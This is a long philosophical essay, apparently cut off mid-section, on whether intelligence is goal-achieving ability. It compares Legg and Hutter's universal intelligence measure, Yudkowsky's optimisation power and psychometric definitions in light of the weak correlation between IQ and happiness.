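# Is intelligence the ability to achieve goals? The argument from happiness and from the choice of goals

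## The puzzle and the terms it turns on

Intelligence is the mental ability, or set of abilities, that people credit to someone who learns quickly, reasons well and solves hard problems. Researchers have never agreed on a much more exact definition. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI). AI researchers mostly define intelligence by success, so that an intelligent agent, whether a person, an animal or a machine, is one that achieves its goals. Legg and Hutter, who are AI researchers, settled on the definition "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Psychologists more often list abilities such as reasoning, planning and learning from experience, and study them through tests, though the psychologist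 Robert Sternberg, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants to attain in life.

Clever people are not noticeably happier than others, although on either approach we would expect them to be. Veenhoven and Choi (2012) describe the common assumption that they should cope better with life. Raj Raghunathan, a marketing professor at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote a book about why this expectation fails. In Refinery29's *Are Smart People Really Unhappy?* (2016), he calls happiness one of people's most important goals and concludes that "smart people should have figured it out".

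### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the puzzle runs like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to reach goals.
2. IQ tests measure intelligence.
3. Happiness is among people's goals, or follows from reaching them.
4. Ability makes a visible difference to how happy people become.
5. So people with high IQ scores should be clearly happier than people with low ones.
6. They are not.

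Step 5 follows from the four premises above it and contradicts step 6. The evidence for step 6 is that IQ and happiness are only weakly linked among individuals. Veenhoven and Choi reviewed 23 studies and found no correlation. Anyone who accepts that evidence has to reject at least one of the four premises, and different sides of the dispute reject different ones.

Many psychologists don't need to accept premise 1. On the psychometric definition, intelligence is the ability, or abilities, that researchers infer from how people's scores on many mental tests vary together. Reaching goals also takes effort, patience and luck. Cyril Burt, one of the psychologists in Legg and Hutter's collection, described intelligence as "intellectual and not emotional or moral" and wrote that testers try to rule out the effects of a child's zeal and industry. If intelligence excludes zeal and industry, it is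 not very surprising when a high scorer fails to carry out her plans.

Fifty-two experts support premise 2, that IQ tests measure intelligence. They signed a statement that intelligence is a very general mental capability and that intelligence tests measure it well. People who hold the broader-competence view disagree because they think that intelligence, or good thinking, includes abilities for living well that standard tests leave out, so a high score is evidence of only part of what matters. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni, who takes this view, argues in Experimental History's *Why aren't smart people happier?* that test items and life problems call for different skills.

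The remaining people hold an optimisation definition, such as Legg and Hutter's. Definitions of this kind treat intelligence as the ability to bring about outcomes that rank high by some goal, across many situations. People who hold one can doubt the tests too. But if they think IQ tests measure goal-reaching ability tolerably well, they have to look for the fault in premise 3 or premise 4. They might say that people care more about status, money or their children than about being happy, and that clever people do get more of what they care about. A reader makes roughly this reply in a comment under Mastroianni's essay.

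Or she might say that people do want happiness but that ability does not visibly affect it. One could reasonably expect an effect, because ability can lead to other advantages. Scientific American's *Can Intelligence Buy You Happiness?* points out that a high IQ opens the way to better education. Education might in turn bring better work and more choices. But temperament and health may determine most of a person's happiness, whatever she achieves. Or ability may help a good deal, with the effect hidden because able people set themselves harder goals. Premise 4 includes the word "visible" to allow for that possibility.

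### Goals, rankings and aspirations

A goal is a state of affairs that an agent acts to bring about. Some goals are means, wanted because they lead to something else, and some are ends, wanted for their own sake. For example, a woman may save money to buy a house, buy the house to live near her sister, and want to live near her sister for no further reason.

In premise 3, happiness can be either an end that people pursue or a by-product of getting other things they want. It is hard to tell which from what people say. Fortune's *Why Smart, Successful People Don’t Value Happiness Enough* (2016) describes a quiz in which a genie offers three wishes. People who would put happiness at or near the top of what they want from life almost never ask the genie for it; they ask for wealth, health, love or power. This is consistent with their wanting happiness less than they claim, but also with their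 asking for the means to happiness and assuming that it will follow.

Most people have many goals and will give up some of one for more of another. A preference ordering represents these trade-offs by ranking possible outcomes from worst to best according to the agent's own preferences. A musician might end up famous and exhausted, obscure and contented, or obscure and exhausted. Nearly everyone would rank the last outcome lowest, but one musician may rank fame with exhaustion first, while another ranks obscurity with contentment first. If each gets her first choice, both have succeeded completely by their own rankings, but a researcher who scored them on contentment would record one success and one failure.

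Whether a person succeeds also depends on her aspiration, the level of achievement that she aims at or would count as success. The aspiration gap is her aspiration minus her achievement. Suppose two students sit the same exam. The first aims at 60 marks and gets 60, so her gap is zero. The second aims at 90 and gets 80, so her gap is 10. If people's satisfaction depends more on the gap than on the achievement, the second student may well be less happy than the first despite her higher mark, but this would not be a reason to think her less able.

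### Happiness, IQ and correlation

Researchers use "happiness" to mean at least two things, life satisfaction and day-to-day feeling. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of her own life, and day-to-day feeling is how pleasant or unpleasant her experience is from hour to hour. The two can differ, as when a new parent rates his life very highly but spends most of the night miserable. Survey questions do not always separate them. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, people say whether, "taken all together", things these days are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. They are giving an overall judgement in words that describe feelings. The difference matters for premise 3 because it is easier to see why reaching one's goals should raise life satisfaction than why it should improve day-to-day feeling.

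An IQ is a test score scaled against a reference population, usually so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread around the mean, is 15. About two thirds of people then score between 85 and 115, and about 2 percent score above 130. An IQ therefore gives a person's standing among other people, rather than an amount of something as a weight in kilograms does.

IQ stands for "intelligence quotient", and the score was originally a quotient. In his 1923 magazine article *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, the psychologist Edwin Boring explained it as the ratio of a child's tested intelligence to the child's physical age. The ratio is multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who does as well as the average twelve-year-old gets 120. This doesn't work for adults because, by Boring's account, test performance stopped improving at about age fourteen, so an adult's quotient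 would fall every year.

Researchers measure how closely IQ and happiness are related with a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the two measures rise together along a straight line. At −1, one falls along a straight line as the other rises, and at 0 there is no straight-line relation between them. The square of *r* is the share of variance in one measure that the other explains, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. "Explains" does not imply causation here. An *r* of 0.5 explains 25 percent of the variance, 0.3 explains 9 percent, and 0.1 explains 1 percent.

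Boring told his readers to think of a capacity with a 60 percent correlation to intelligence as 60 percent intelligence and 40 percent something else. The modern calculation squares the correlation, which makes the share 36 percent.

Suppose that IQ and happiness both follow a bell curve and that the correlation between them, *r*, is 0.1. If two people are picked at random, the one with the higher IQ will be the happier one about 53 times in 100. With no correlation it would be 50 times, and with an *r* of 0.6 it would be about 70. Whether 53 in 100 counts as "clearly happier" depends on how large a difference one had reason to expect, and premises 1 to 4 don't specify this. That makes the argument loose, because someone who expected ability to matter only a little could accept all four premises and not be troubled by a small correlation.

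### What a definition is for

Premises 1 and 2 both look like claims about what intelligence is. Whether a study can settle them depends on what the person offering the definition is trying to do, though people often argue as though one good study would be enough. Hitchcock's practical guide, *Definition*, distinguishes between reporting what a word means, stipulating what it shall mean, and using a definition to advocate a position. For intelligence, the aims worth distinguishing are reporting how people use the word, fixing a measure, and picking out a property worth theorising about.

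Dictionary makers report how words are used. Hitchcock treats such a report as a hypothesis, which has to explain how speakers use the word without being too narrow or too broad. Defining "house" as a building for a single family is too narrow, because a duplex can correctly be called a fine house. Defining it as any building for people to live in is too broad, because it would include apartment blocks. The claim that "intelligence", in ordinary English, means the ability to achieve goals has to meet the same standard. It has a serious problem if competent speakers call a brilliant mathematician intelligent while agreeing that he has never got anything he wanted out of life. The relevant evidence is how people talk. Happiness surveys have little bearing on the question, except that a weak correlation between intelligence and happiness ensures that there are plenty of clever, unhappy people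 to talk about.

When Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test," he was instead stipulating a measure so that psychologists could discuss their results without arguing about the word. A stipulation, as Hitchcock puts it, is neither true nor false, so no correlation can refute one. If psychologists had found that high scorers were very unhappy, they would have learned something about high scorers, but the finding would not have shown Boring's definition to be false.

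Operationalism is the doctrine that a concept means nothing more than the procedure for measuring it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), a method of measurement that defines a concept is automatically valid, and asking whether it is a good method makes sense only if the concept has some wider meaning. Under Boring's definition, premise 2 (that IQ tests measure intelligence) is therefore true but uninformative. Boring himself called the definition narrow, offered it as a starting point until further observation allowed psychologists to extend it, and wished that they had picked a more technical term in the first place.

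Stipulating a definition of intelligence makes one premise true by definition and leaves the other in need of evidence. If a psychologist follows Boring and defines intelligence as whatever the tests test, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 becomes the factual claim that whatever the tests test also enables people to reach their goals. If an AI researcher instead defines intelligence as the ability to reach goals, premise 1 is true by definition, but premise 2 becomes the factual claim that the people who do well on tests are the people who are good at getting what they aim for. Nobody is entitled to stipulate both, because that would assume that test scores and the ability to reach goals go together, which is a matter for research.

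In practice, people shift between the two. Hitchcock warns anyone who stipulates a meaning for a word against relying on the emotional and evaluative associations it already had. He also borrows the term "impact equivocation" for technical vocabulary that misleads the public even when experts mean no harm by it. "Intelligence" is a plausible example. A psychologist may use it to mean only how a child ranks on a set of tests, while the child's parent hears a prediction of how the child's life will go. The puzzle probably seems paradoxical partly because of this shift in meaning.

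Evidence bears most interestingly on the remaining aim, which is to pick out a property worth theorising about. Chemists did this for gold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) recounts John Locke's distinction between the idea that people attach to the word "gold" (a yellow, malleable, fusible body) and the inner constitution on which those qualities depend. Finding that constitution requires studying gold, not the word. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a related activity, explication, in which a theorist keeps the central uses of a word and departs from the others where that helps. He asked that the result be similar in meaning to the old word, exact, fruitful and simple. A mismatch with ordinary speech is therefore not by itself an objection to an explication.

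Legg and Hutter's definition belongs mostly here. They looked for features that recurred across the definitions they had collected, which meets the requirement of similarity, and combined those features into one sentence. They think it is difficult to argue that any definition is objectively the correct one, though some are more concise, precise and general than others.

The psychologists Gignac and Szodorai (2024), in *Defining intelligence*, define both intelligence as a property and a way to measure it. As PS-Wiki records the first definition, human intelligence is a person's maximal capacity "to achieve a novel goal successfully" using perceptual and cognitive processes. The operational definition replaces the novel goal with a novel standardised task that has veridical scoring, meaning that answers are marked against a correct one. Having both definitions lets researchers ask whether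 the measure is a good one. Few of the goals people set themselves have a correct answer, and research can address how much this matters.

A definition that picks out a property can fail, but seldom all at once. Suppose that people who were good at reaching one kind of goal turned out to be no better than anyone else at reaching other kinds. The phrase "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" would still make sense, but it would name only an average, of little use for explaining or predicting anything. The weak link between intelligence and happiness also counts against the definition by degrees. It makes the property look less useful to the extent that people aim at happiness, or get it by reaching their other goals, and that ability can visibly change how happy they are. If either assumption is false, someone who accepts the optimisation definition should expect a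 weak link.

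## Intelligence as the ability to reach goals

People who define intelligence as the ability to reach goals usually want to compare agents that could never take the same test. An AI researcher may want to know whether one program is more intelligent than another, or more intelligent than a dog. IQ is little help because it only ranks a person against other people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted an absolute measure instead, because some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and new technology would keep changing the comparison group.

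### The case for the definition

The abilities that people admire in each other can be poor evidence of intelligence in anything else. People once treated memory and arithmetic as hallmarks of human intelligence, but both are trivial for a computer. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) makes a similar complaint about IQ tests. He imagines the Wright brothers trying to build an aeroplane using a "Fly-Q" test, standardised on the average pigeon, which gives marks for wingspan and manoeuvrability. The test would measure how much their machine resembled a good pigeon, but they needed a measure of lift, which works for pigeons and aeroplanes alike. Defining intelligence by success is meant to provide a measure that works for different kinds of minds.

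The definition also gives a reason for grouping certain abilities together. The statement by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, abstract thinking and learning from experience, but the list doesn't explain why it includes these abilities but not a good singing voice. Legg and Hutter answer that each of them helps an agent reach its goals, and that an agent without one of them would cope with fewer situations. They regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities. Another kind of agent might produce the same effect with capacities that humans lack.

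This definition also explains why intelligence matters. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent with no goals might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but nobody could observe its intelligence, and it would make no practical difference. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, argues that an AI that can reliably bring about the outcomes it ranks highly can do enormous good or harm, and that this will affect people who deny it is "really intelligent" as much as everyone else.

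Legg and Hutter argue that their definition captures what other definitions share. They collected 18 definitions from dictionaries, encyclopedias and expert groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers, and found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual who interacts with an environment, it helps the individual succeed at something, and it involves adapting to different objectives and environments. Success implies a goal, so they included goals in the definition. An individual only needs to adapt if it can't know in advance what it will face, so they included a wide range of environments. They left out learning and understanding because an individual that lacked them would do badly in most environments anyway.

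The collection is good evidence that people connect intelligence with adapting and solving problems, but weaker evidence that they connect it with goals. The word "goal", alone or in a compound, appears in nine of the 18 definitions by AI researchers, in two of the 35 by psychologists, and in none of the 18 from dictionaries and groups. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter work mainly from ten psychologists' definitions that they consider similar in perspective, so it's not surprising that the ten agree.

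Legg and Hutter discuss some of the awkward definitions separately. One psychologist defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge a person possesses. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent, which is a good objection. Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet intelligence test, called intelligence "the ability to carry on abstract thinking". The two reply that this shifts the problem to defining abstract thinking. That is fair, but a definition based on goals arguably has a similar problem, and their formula avoids it only by replacing goals with a number.

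### A score across all environments

Legg and Hutter take that number from reinforcement learning, a branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. At each step, an agent chooses an action, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. People train animals in the same way, since a rat can't understand instructions.

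In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the time, and always guessing two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, a good player will notice this after some rounds and start guessing two.

The score of an agent π is a sum over environments μ:

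Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward is at most 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, meaning the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Legg and Hutter use expected reward because an intelligent choice can turn out badly. They imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering yes, and the man keeps it if the player answers no. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player answers yes. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who answers yes in round 13. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer no and survive, but nobody would call that intelligent. This matters for research on people because each life happens only once, so a survey of how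 it went also reflects luck.

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but not complex, since a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length is complex, because the shortest way to describe it is usually to write it out. The remaining term, 2^(−K(μ)), is the environment's weight in the total. An environment with a 10-bit program has half the weight of one with a 9-bit program.

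The environments have to be weighted unequally because there are infinitely many of them, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. If a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. A polynomial can also produce 2, 4, 6, 8 and continue with 58, but anyone who gave that answer would be marked wrong. When simple environments have more weight, agents that bet on simple patterns do better on average.

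Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that there are only three environments.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity, K | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Weight, 2^(−K) | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.03125 |
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.003 = 0.253, and Agent B scores 0.125 + 0.100 + 0.028 = 0.253. By this measure they are equally intelligent, although B does far better in two of the three environments. A makes up the difference in the simplest environment, where it does well and B does tolerably.

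The same thing happens with the full formula. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on how it does in environments with a complexity of 100 or less, while almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter would accept some consequences of this. They compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off and usually repeats the best one. Deep Blue gets the lower score because it can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment among many. That seems right for a measure of general ability. Legg and Hutter also wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

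### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on its language, or more precisely on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Suppose that on a different machine the first two environments in the table swap complexities, so that environment 1 has a K of 3 and environment 2 has a K of 2. Agent B now scores 0.291 and agent A scores 0.166, so B counts as clearly more intelligent, although the agents and environments have not changed.

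The choice of machine matters more in Legg and Hutter's formula than it does for many other purposes. Two machines' estimates of complexity differ by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a string that takes a million bits to describe. But in the formula K is in the exponent, so a difference of 10 bits multiplies or divides an environment's weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

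In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Their example is AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no real computer could run. AIXI gets the highest possible score on the reference machine it was designed for. Leike and Hutter invent an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while every other first action leads to the maximum. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99 percent of the total weight. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.99, no matter how foolishly it behaves afterwards.

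Leike and Hutter also prove that for any rule a computer could follow, including "do nothing", some reference machine gives it nearly the highest possible score. They conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

One can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But it is hard to say what a natural machine would be. Müller tried to find out by considering how easily different machines can imitate each other, but found no answer in the mathematics. Leike and Hutter also consider requiring that the machine be easy to imitate on some trusted machine, but note that one would then have to choose the trusted machine.

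These results are a serious problem for the formula and a smaller one for the informal definition. We can still say that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but we can't expect to work out mathematically how much each environment should count. The same problem arises when we compare people. If one man is excellent at exams and investments, and another at friendship and bringing up children, which of them is better at reaching goals depends on how much weight we give to each area, and sensible people could weight them differently.

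### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's measure starts from a single outcome rather than a set of environments. In *Optimization*, he calculates the share of possible outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it got. The smaller this share, the less likely it is that an outcome picked at random would have been as good. If some outcomes count for more than others, he adds up their weights instead of counting them.

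These shares can be extremely small, so Yudkowsky converts them into bits. He takes the base-2 logarithm of one divided by the share, which is the number of times the set of outcomes must be halved to get down to that share. A share of one in a million corresponds to about 20 bits of optimisation power. A car represents far more, because a Toyota Corolla contains something like 10^29 atoms and hardly any of the ways of arranging them would produce a car.

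Suppose a person's life could turn out in 1,024 equally weighted ways. Anna would be equally content with any of 512 of them, and she gets one of those. By her ranking, half of all the outcomes are at least as good as hers, so she scores 1 bit. Ben ranks all 1,024 without ties and gets his eighth choice. Eight of the 1,024 outcomes, or one in 128, are at least as good as his by his ranking, so he scores 7 bits.

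Anna has everything she wants and Ben doesn't. If Ben aimed at his first choice, which would have been worth 10 bits, he has an aspiration gap and she has none, yet his score is much higher than hers. It follows from the definitions alone that one person can have more optimisation power than another and be less satisfied. Ben's higher score doesn't show that he is abler. Anna could not have scored more than 1 bit however clever she was, because she doesn't prefer any outcome to the one she got. To find out how able she is, we would have to see her try for something rarer.

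The number of bits also depends on how we divide up the possible outcomes. If we treated the 512 lives that Anna likes as a single outcome, because the differences between them don't matter to her, there would be 513 outcomes and only one would be good enough for her. She would then score 9 bits, though her life would be exactly the same. A commenter under *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* asked Yudkowsky how he would choose a measure over outcomes, since real-world outcomes are not discrete and can't simply be counted. This is Leike and Hutter's problem in another form, because in both cases somebody has to supply the weights.

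Another difficulty is that rare outcomes can be easy to reach. Anyone who orders one particular book from a catalogue of a million titles has achieved about 20 bits. A commenter named Toby offered Yudkowsky a clearer example. One program has to output 10 million binary digits that are all the same. Only two strings qualify, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. Another program has to output 10 million digits that make a pleasant song when played as an audio file. Many more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits, though most people would say writing the song takes more intelligence.

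Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a short solution occurs to us without apparent effort. If an agent could only submit random strings and hear whether each was right, the first task really would be harder. He therefore treats bits as a basic quantity from which one could build a more complicated notion of what impresses people. This position is consistent, but on it the bits by themselves measure how rare an outcome was, not how clever anyone had to be to get it.

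Luck is a problem here too, since Ben may have reached his eighth choice by chance. Yudkowsky would therefore judge the plan instead of the outcome, by counting how many possible plans had an expected value at least as high as the one the agent chose. This requires knowing how strongly the agent prefers some outcomes to others and having a sound estimate of what each plan would lead to. An observer who knows less than the agent will underrate its plans. One sign of this would be the agent repeatedly doing better than the observer predicted.

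Yudkowsky restated the idea in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), which ends with the definition "'Intelligence' is efficient cross-domain optimization." "Cross-domain" means that success at one kind of task is not enough, which is also what Legg and Hutter mean by a wide range of environments. Several later posts on how to measure optimisation link to his, including "Towards Measures of Optimisation" and "Optimisation Measures: Desiderata, Impossibility, Proposals", both from 2023.

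### Whose goals count

The two measures differ most in where the goals come from. In Legg and Hutter's formula, each environment comes with its own reward, which the agent is supposed to pursue. A chess player might not care about winning and much prefer to arrange the pieces in pretty patterns. If the reward is for winning, she gets nothing, however good she is at patterns. Yudkowsky would use her own ranking of the positions. Since pretty patterns are presumably rare among possible positions, she might score very highly.

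Legg and Hutter's approach makes agents easier to compare. They all face the same rewards, so nobody needs to find out what each one wants. A happiness survey similarly scores everyone on how happy they are, whether or not they were all aiming for happiness.

Of the psychologists, Sternberg is closer to Yudkowsky, since he defines intelligence as skill in achieving whatever a person wants in life. On that view, a basketball player and an actress can be equally intelligent because each has achieved her own aim. But comparing their intelligence requires a way to compare success at different aims. Yudkowsky explains why we can't average how valuable people's outcomes are to them. A scale of value has no fixed zero or unit, so adding 3 to every number or multiplying them all by 5 leaves a person's preferences unchanged. If Anna rates her life 8 and Ben rates his 50, each on their own scale, we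 learn nothing by comparing the numbers. Counting outcomes avoids this problem because it uses only the order in which a person ranks them.

Legg and Hutter are aware that rewards don't really come from the environment. The universe contains no rewards for particular agents, and the pain of touching something hot comes from the person who touches it. They suggest that a more accurate account would separate the agent, the environment and a system that turns the state of the environment into rewards. But they can't allow the agent to control the rewards completely, because the best agent would then give itself the maximum reward all the time and the measure would become meaningless. They say the human equivalent might be taking drugs.

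People can do something milder by learning to want less. Suppose Ben becomes equally content with any of his top 512 outcomes. He still has his old eighth choice, but it now satisfies him completely. His score on Yudkowsky's measure has fallen from 7 bits to 1. His score on Legg and Hutter's measure hasn't changed, because he can't alter the rewards. Becoming content raises his score on neither measure, though some people would consider it the most intelligent thing he ever did. Yudkowsky would probably not object, since he holds that powerful optimisers can have very different preferences, including bad ones.

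### Inferring preferences from behaviour

If the score depends on the agent's own ranking, we have to find out what that ranking is. In a comment under *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson worried that unless we limit the preferences an agent could have, we can explain any behaviour as successful pursuit of some preference. For example, we could say that a man who falls down the stairs wanted to be at the bottom. Hanson found it interesting that this doesn't seem to cause much trouble in practice.

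Yudkowsky answers that a claim about an agent's preferences must be justified by the predictions it makes possible. An observer uses some of the evidence to work out what the agent wants and some to work out how good it is at getting it, then predicts what the agent will do next. If mentioning preferences doesn't improve the predictions, the observer should stop mentioning them. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky gives the example of a lottery that "wanted" a particular set of six numbers to win. Nobody could have used this want to predict the numbers in advance, and it takes as long to describe as the numbers themselves. By contrast, it's much easier to predict that Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves.

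He also points out that most things we describe as having preferences keep the same ones for much longer than we need to observe them, and that similar things tend to have similar preferences. Both are broadly true of people, which probably explains Hanson's remark about practice. But the answer works best where there is one clear aim, as in chess. A lawyer might say she wants to be happy, yet work eighty hours a week and be miserable. Her hours and mood would fit either explanation, that she wants status and is good at getting it or that she wants happiness and is bad at getting it. We would learn more by telling her about an equally or less prestigious job that made people happier and seeing whether she applied.

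Some people may have no consistent ranking to discover. A commenter, Lara Foster, suggested that a schoolgirl might prefer Billy to Joey, Joey to Micky and Micky to Billy. Yudkowsky says we can't interpret a system that goes round in a circle like this as optimising at all, unless the stages of the cycle are valuable in themselves. Another commenter argued that many apparent circles aren't inconsistent. If a jailer offers you food, water or a good book every few hours, you won't choose the same thing each time, because you won't want food again when you have just eaten.

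Yudkowsky takes a high score in bits as a sign that an optimiser was at work, because the outcome would have been so improbable without one. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that we also need to know how probable the outcome would have been with one. If any optimiser in the situation would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that there was no optimiser, even though chance produces something that good only once in 1,024 times. Similarly, we can't judge a person's achievement without some idea of what able people usually manage in the same circumstances.

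### Wealth and power

Hanson also objected that the measure did not clearly distinguish intelligence from other advantages. Wealth and power, he wrote, "also allow people to achieve apriori unlikely goals". An heiress who wants a particular house can simply buy it, while a poorer woman might need ten years of careful planning to do so. Both reach the same rare outcome, so if they rank the possible houses the same way, they score the same number of bits.

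Another commenter suggested that wealth is just a way of outsourcing intelligence, since someone who buys a phone is paying clever engineers to design it. This may be a good description of wealth, but it doesn't help us measure how much of the intelligence was the heiress's own.

Yudkowsky had already said that he would divide optimisation power by the resources used, which is why he calls intelligence *efficient* optimisation. In the later forum post *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, a summary of his reply to Hanson adds the alternative of dividing by the amount of optimisation that had already gone into the system. A measure of intelligence has to account for resources in some way. Evolution has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it had 3.85 billion years and an enormous number of trials. Yudkowsky thinks human engineers with the same advantages would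 have done overwhelmingly better.

Hanson mainly argued that simply dividing by the resources used "makes little sense", and Yudkowsky agreed that the method was naive. He compared a mind that achieves 40 bits using a trillion computing steps with one that achieves 80 bits using two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion steps, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Someone guessing at random needs about a trillion guesses to hit a 40-bit target, and with two trillion guesses he can expect to reach only about 41 bits. Reaching 80 bits with twice the resources is therefore far more impressive, even though the ratio is the same. The ratio can also be higher for people who attempt very little. A person who spends one cent to achieve 1 bit gets 100 bits per dollar, while someone who spends a dollar to achieve 30 bits gets only 30.

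Instead, Hanson proposed using a production function, which economists use to relate a firm's output to its inputs. For a given task, we write output as a function of all the inputs and features of the system, then ask how much output rises when one of them increases and the others stay the same. For the two women, we would ask how much a little more money improves a person's chance of getting the house, and separately how much a little more ability does. This addresses the objection about wealth because it treats wealth and ability as separate inputs.

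Yudkowsky had several replies. The mildest was that a rate of increase is also one quantity divided by another, so Hanson was still dividing. A better one was that production functions work best when inputs and outputs come in interchangeable units, such as tonnes of steel, and information rarely does. If someone writes an essay by drawing on a thousand different memories, it's unclear how much she has used or produced. Economists usually solve this by looking at market prices, but those depend on buyers and sellers, who will value things badly if they are stupid. We also couldn't use a society's own prices to measure how intelligent the society is.

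He also wanted to look at an unfamiliar mind and work out both what it wants and how intelligent it is, without assuming either. A production function doesn't allow this, because somebody has to say in advance what the output is. This reply is strong if the subject is an alien or a new kind of AI, but much weaker for people, who have a good deal in common and can tell us something about what they want. Hanson's proposal seems to measure the right thing for humans, provided that we can agree on the output.

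Yudkowsky eventually conceded that dividing by total resources was "handwaving". He fell back on a partial ordering, in which one agent is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. If two agents have different resources, the ordering may not rank them. For people, this means comparing those who started with similar money, health and connections. But we should be careful about which resources we hold equal. If a woman becomes rich because she is clever, comparing her only with equally rich people removes part of the effect we were trying to measure.

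Legg and Hutter avoid the objection about wealth. In their formula an agent is only a rule for choosing actions, and every agent in an environment has the same actions available, so it can't bring money with it. They also choose not to count computing resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they say, we wouldn't think it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. They are probably right about how people use the word "intelligent". But their answer to the wealth objection wouldn't work in studies of people, because nobody can give everyone the same starting position in life.

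### From the definition to a test

Researchers need a number for each person to find out whether intelligence and happiness go together, and neither measure provides one. No program can calculate K for every environment, so Legg and Hutter's score can only be approximate in practice. Yudkowsky says that nobody can measure optimisation power exactly on real problems. All three regard this as acceptable in a definition. Legg and Hutter compare it with defining a random sequence as one that has no pattern. We can never check a sequence for every pattern, but a definition that mentioned only the patterns we know how to check would include sequences that are not random.

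Legg and Hutter suggest that a computer could generate many environments at random, and an examiner could then test the agent in each and weight the results by complexity. Hernández-Orallo had already built a related test, the C-Test, which asks people to complete sequences and uses a version of complexity that a computer can calculate. The sequence a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g and has a complexity of 12. Legg and Hutter report that the results for humans were intuitively reasonable, and they knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test.

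These questions look much like those in an ordinary IQ test. This gives someone who holds the optimisation definition a reason to take IQ seriously, since finding the simplest pattern that fits the facts ought to help with almost any goal. But Legg and Hutter's criticism of the C-Test, that succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator", applies to most IQ tests as well. The person taking the test only has to predict what comes next. She doesn't have to act, see what happens and try something else, as she would when looking for a job or trying to save a marriage.

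## Intelligence as what mental tests have in common

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. The psychometric definition of intelligence is based on this fact. One might have expected the opposite, since a child who spends her evenings on Latin has less time for arithmetic.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman described experiments on 123 people, most of them pupils at a village school in Berkshire or at a preparatory school that sent boys to Harrow. He had people compare shades of grey, small weights and the pitch of two notes. He then checked whether those who could detect the finest differences also did well in class, seemed clever to their teachers or showed common sense outside school.

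These are the correlations he found at the preparatory school. "English" covers all the lessons that the masters taught in English, such as history and geography, and "pitch" is the ability to tell two notes apart.

| | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classics | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| French | | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| English | | | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
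| Mathematics | | | | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Pitch | | | | | 0.40 |

All fifteen correlations are positive. Their exact values are less trustworthy, because the figures for pitch come from only 22 boys and the smaller correlations could easily be wrong by 0.1 or more. Even so, musical talent correlated more strongly with skill at Latin and Greek than with an ear for pitch.

### The one-factor model

Spearman's explanation was that every test draws on something common to all of them and on something of its own. In modern notation:

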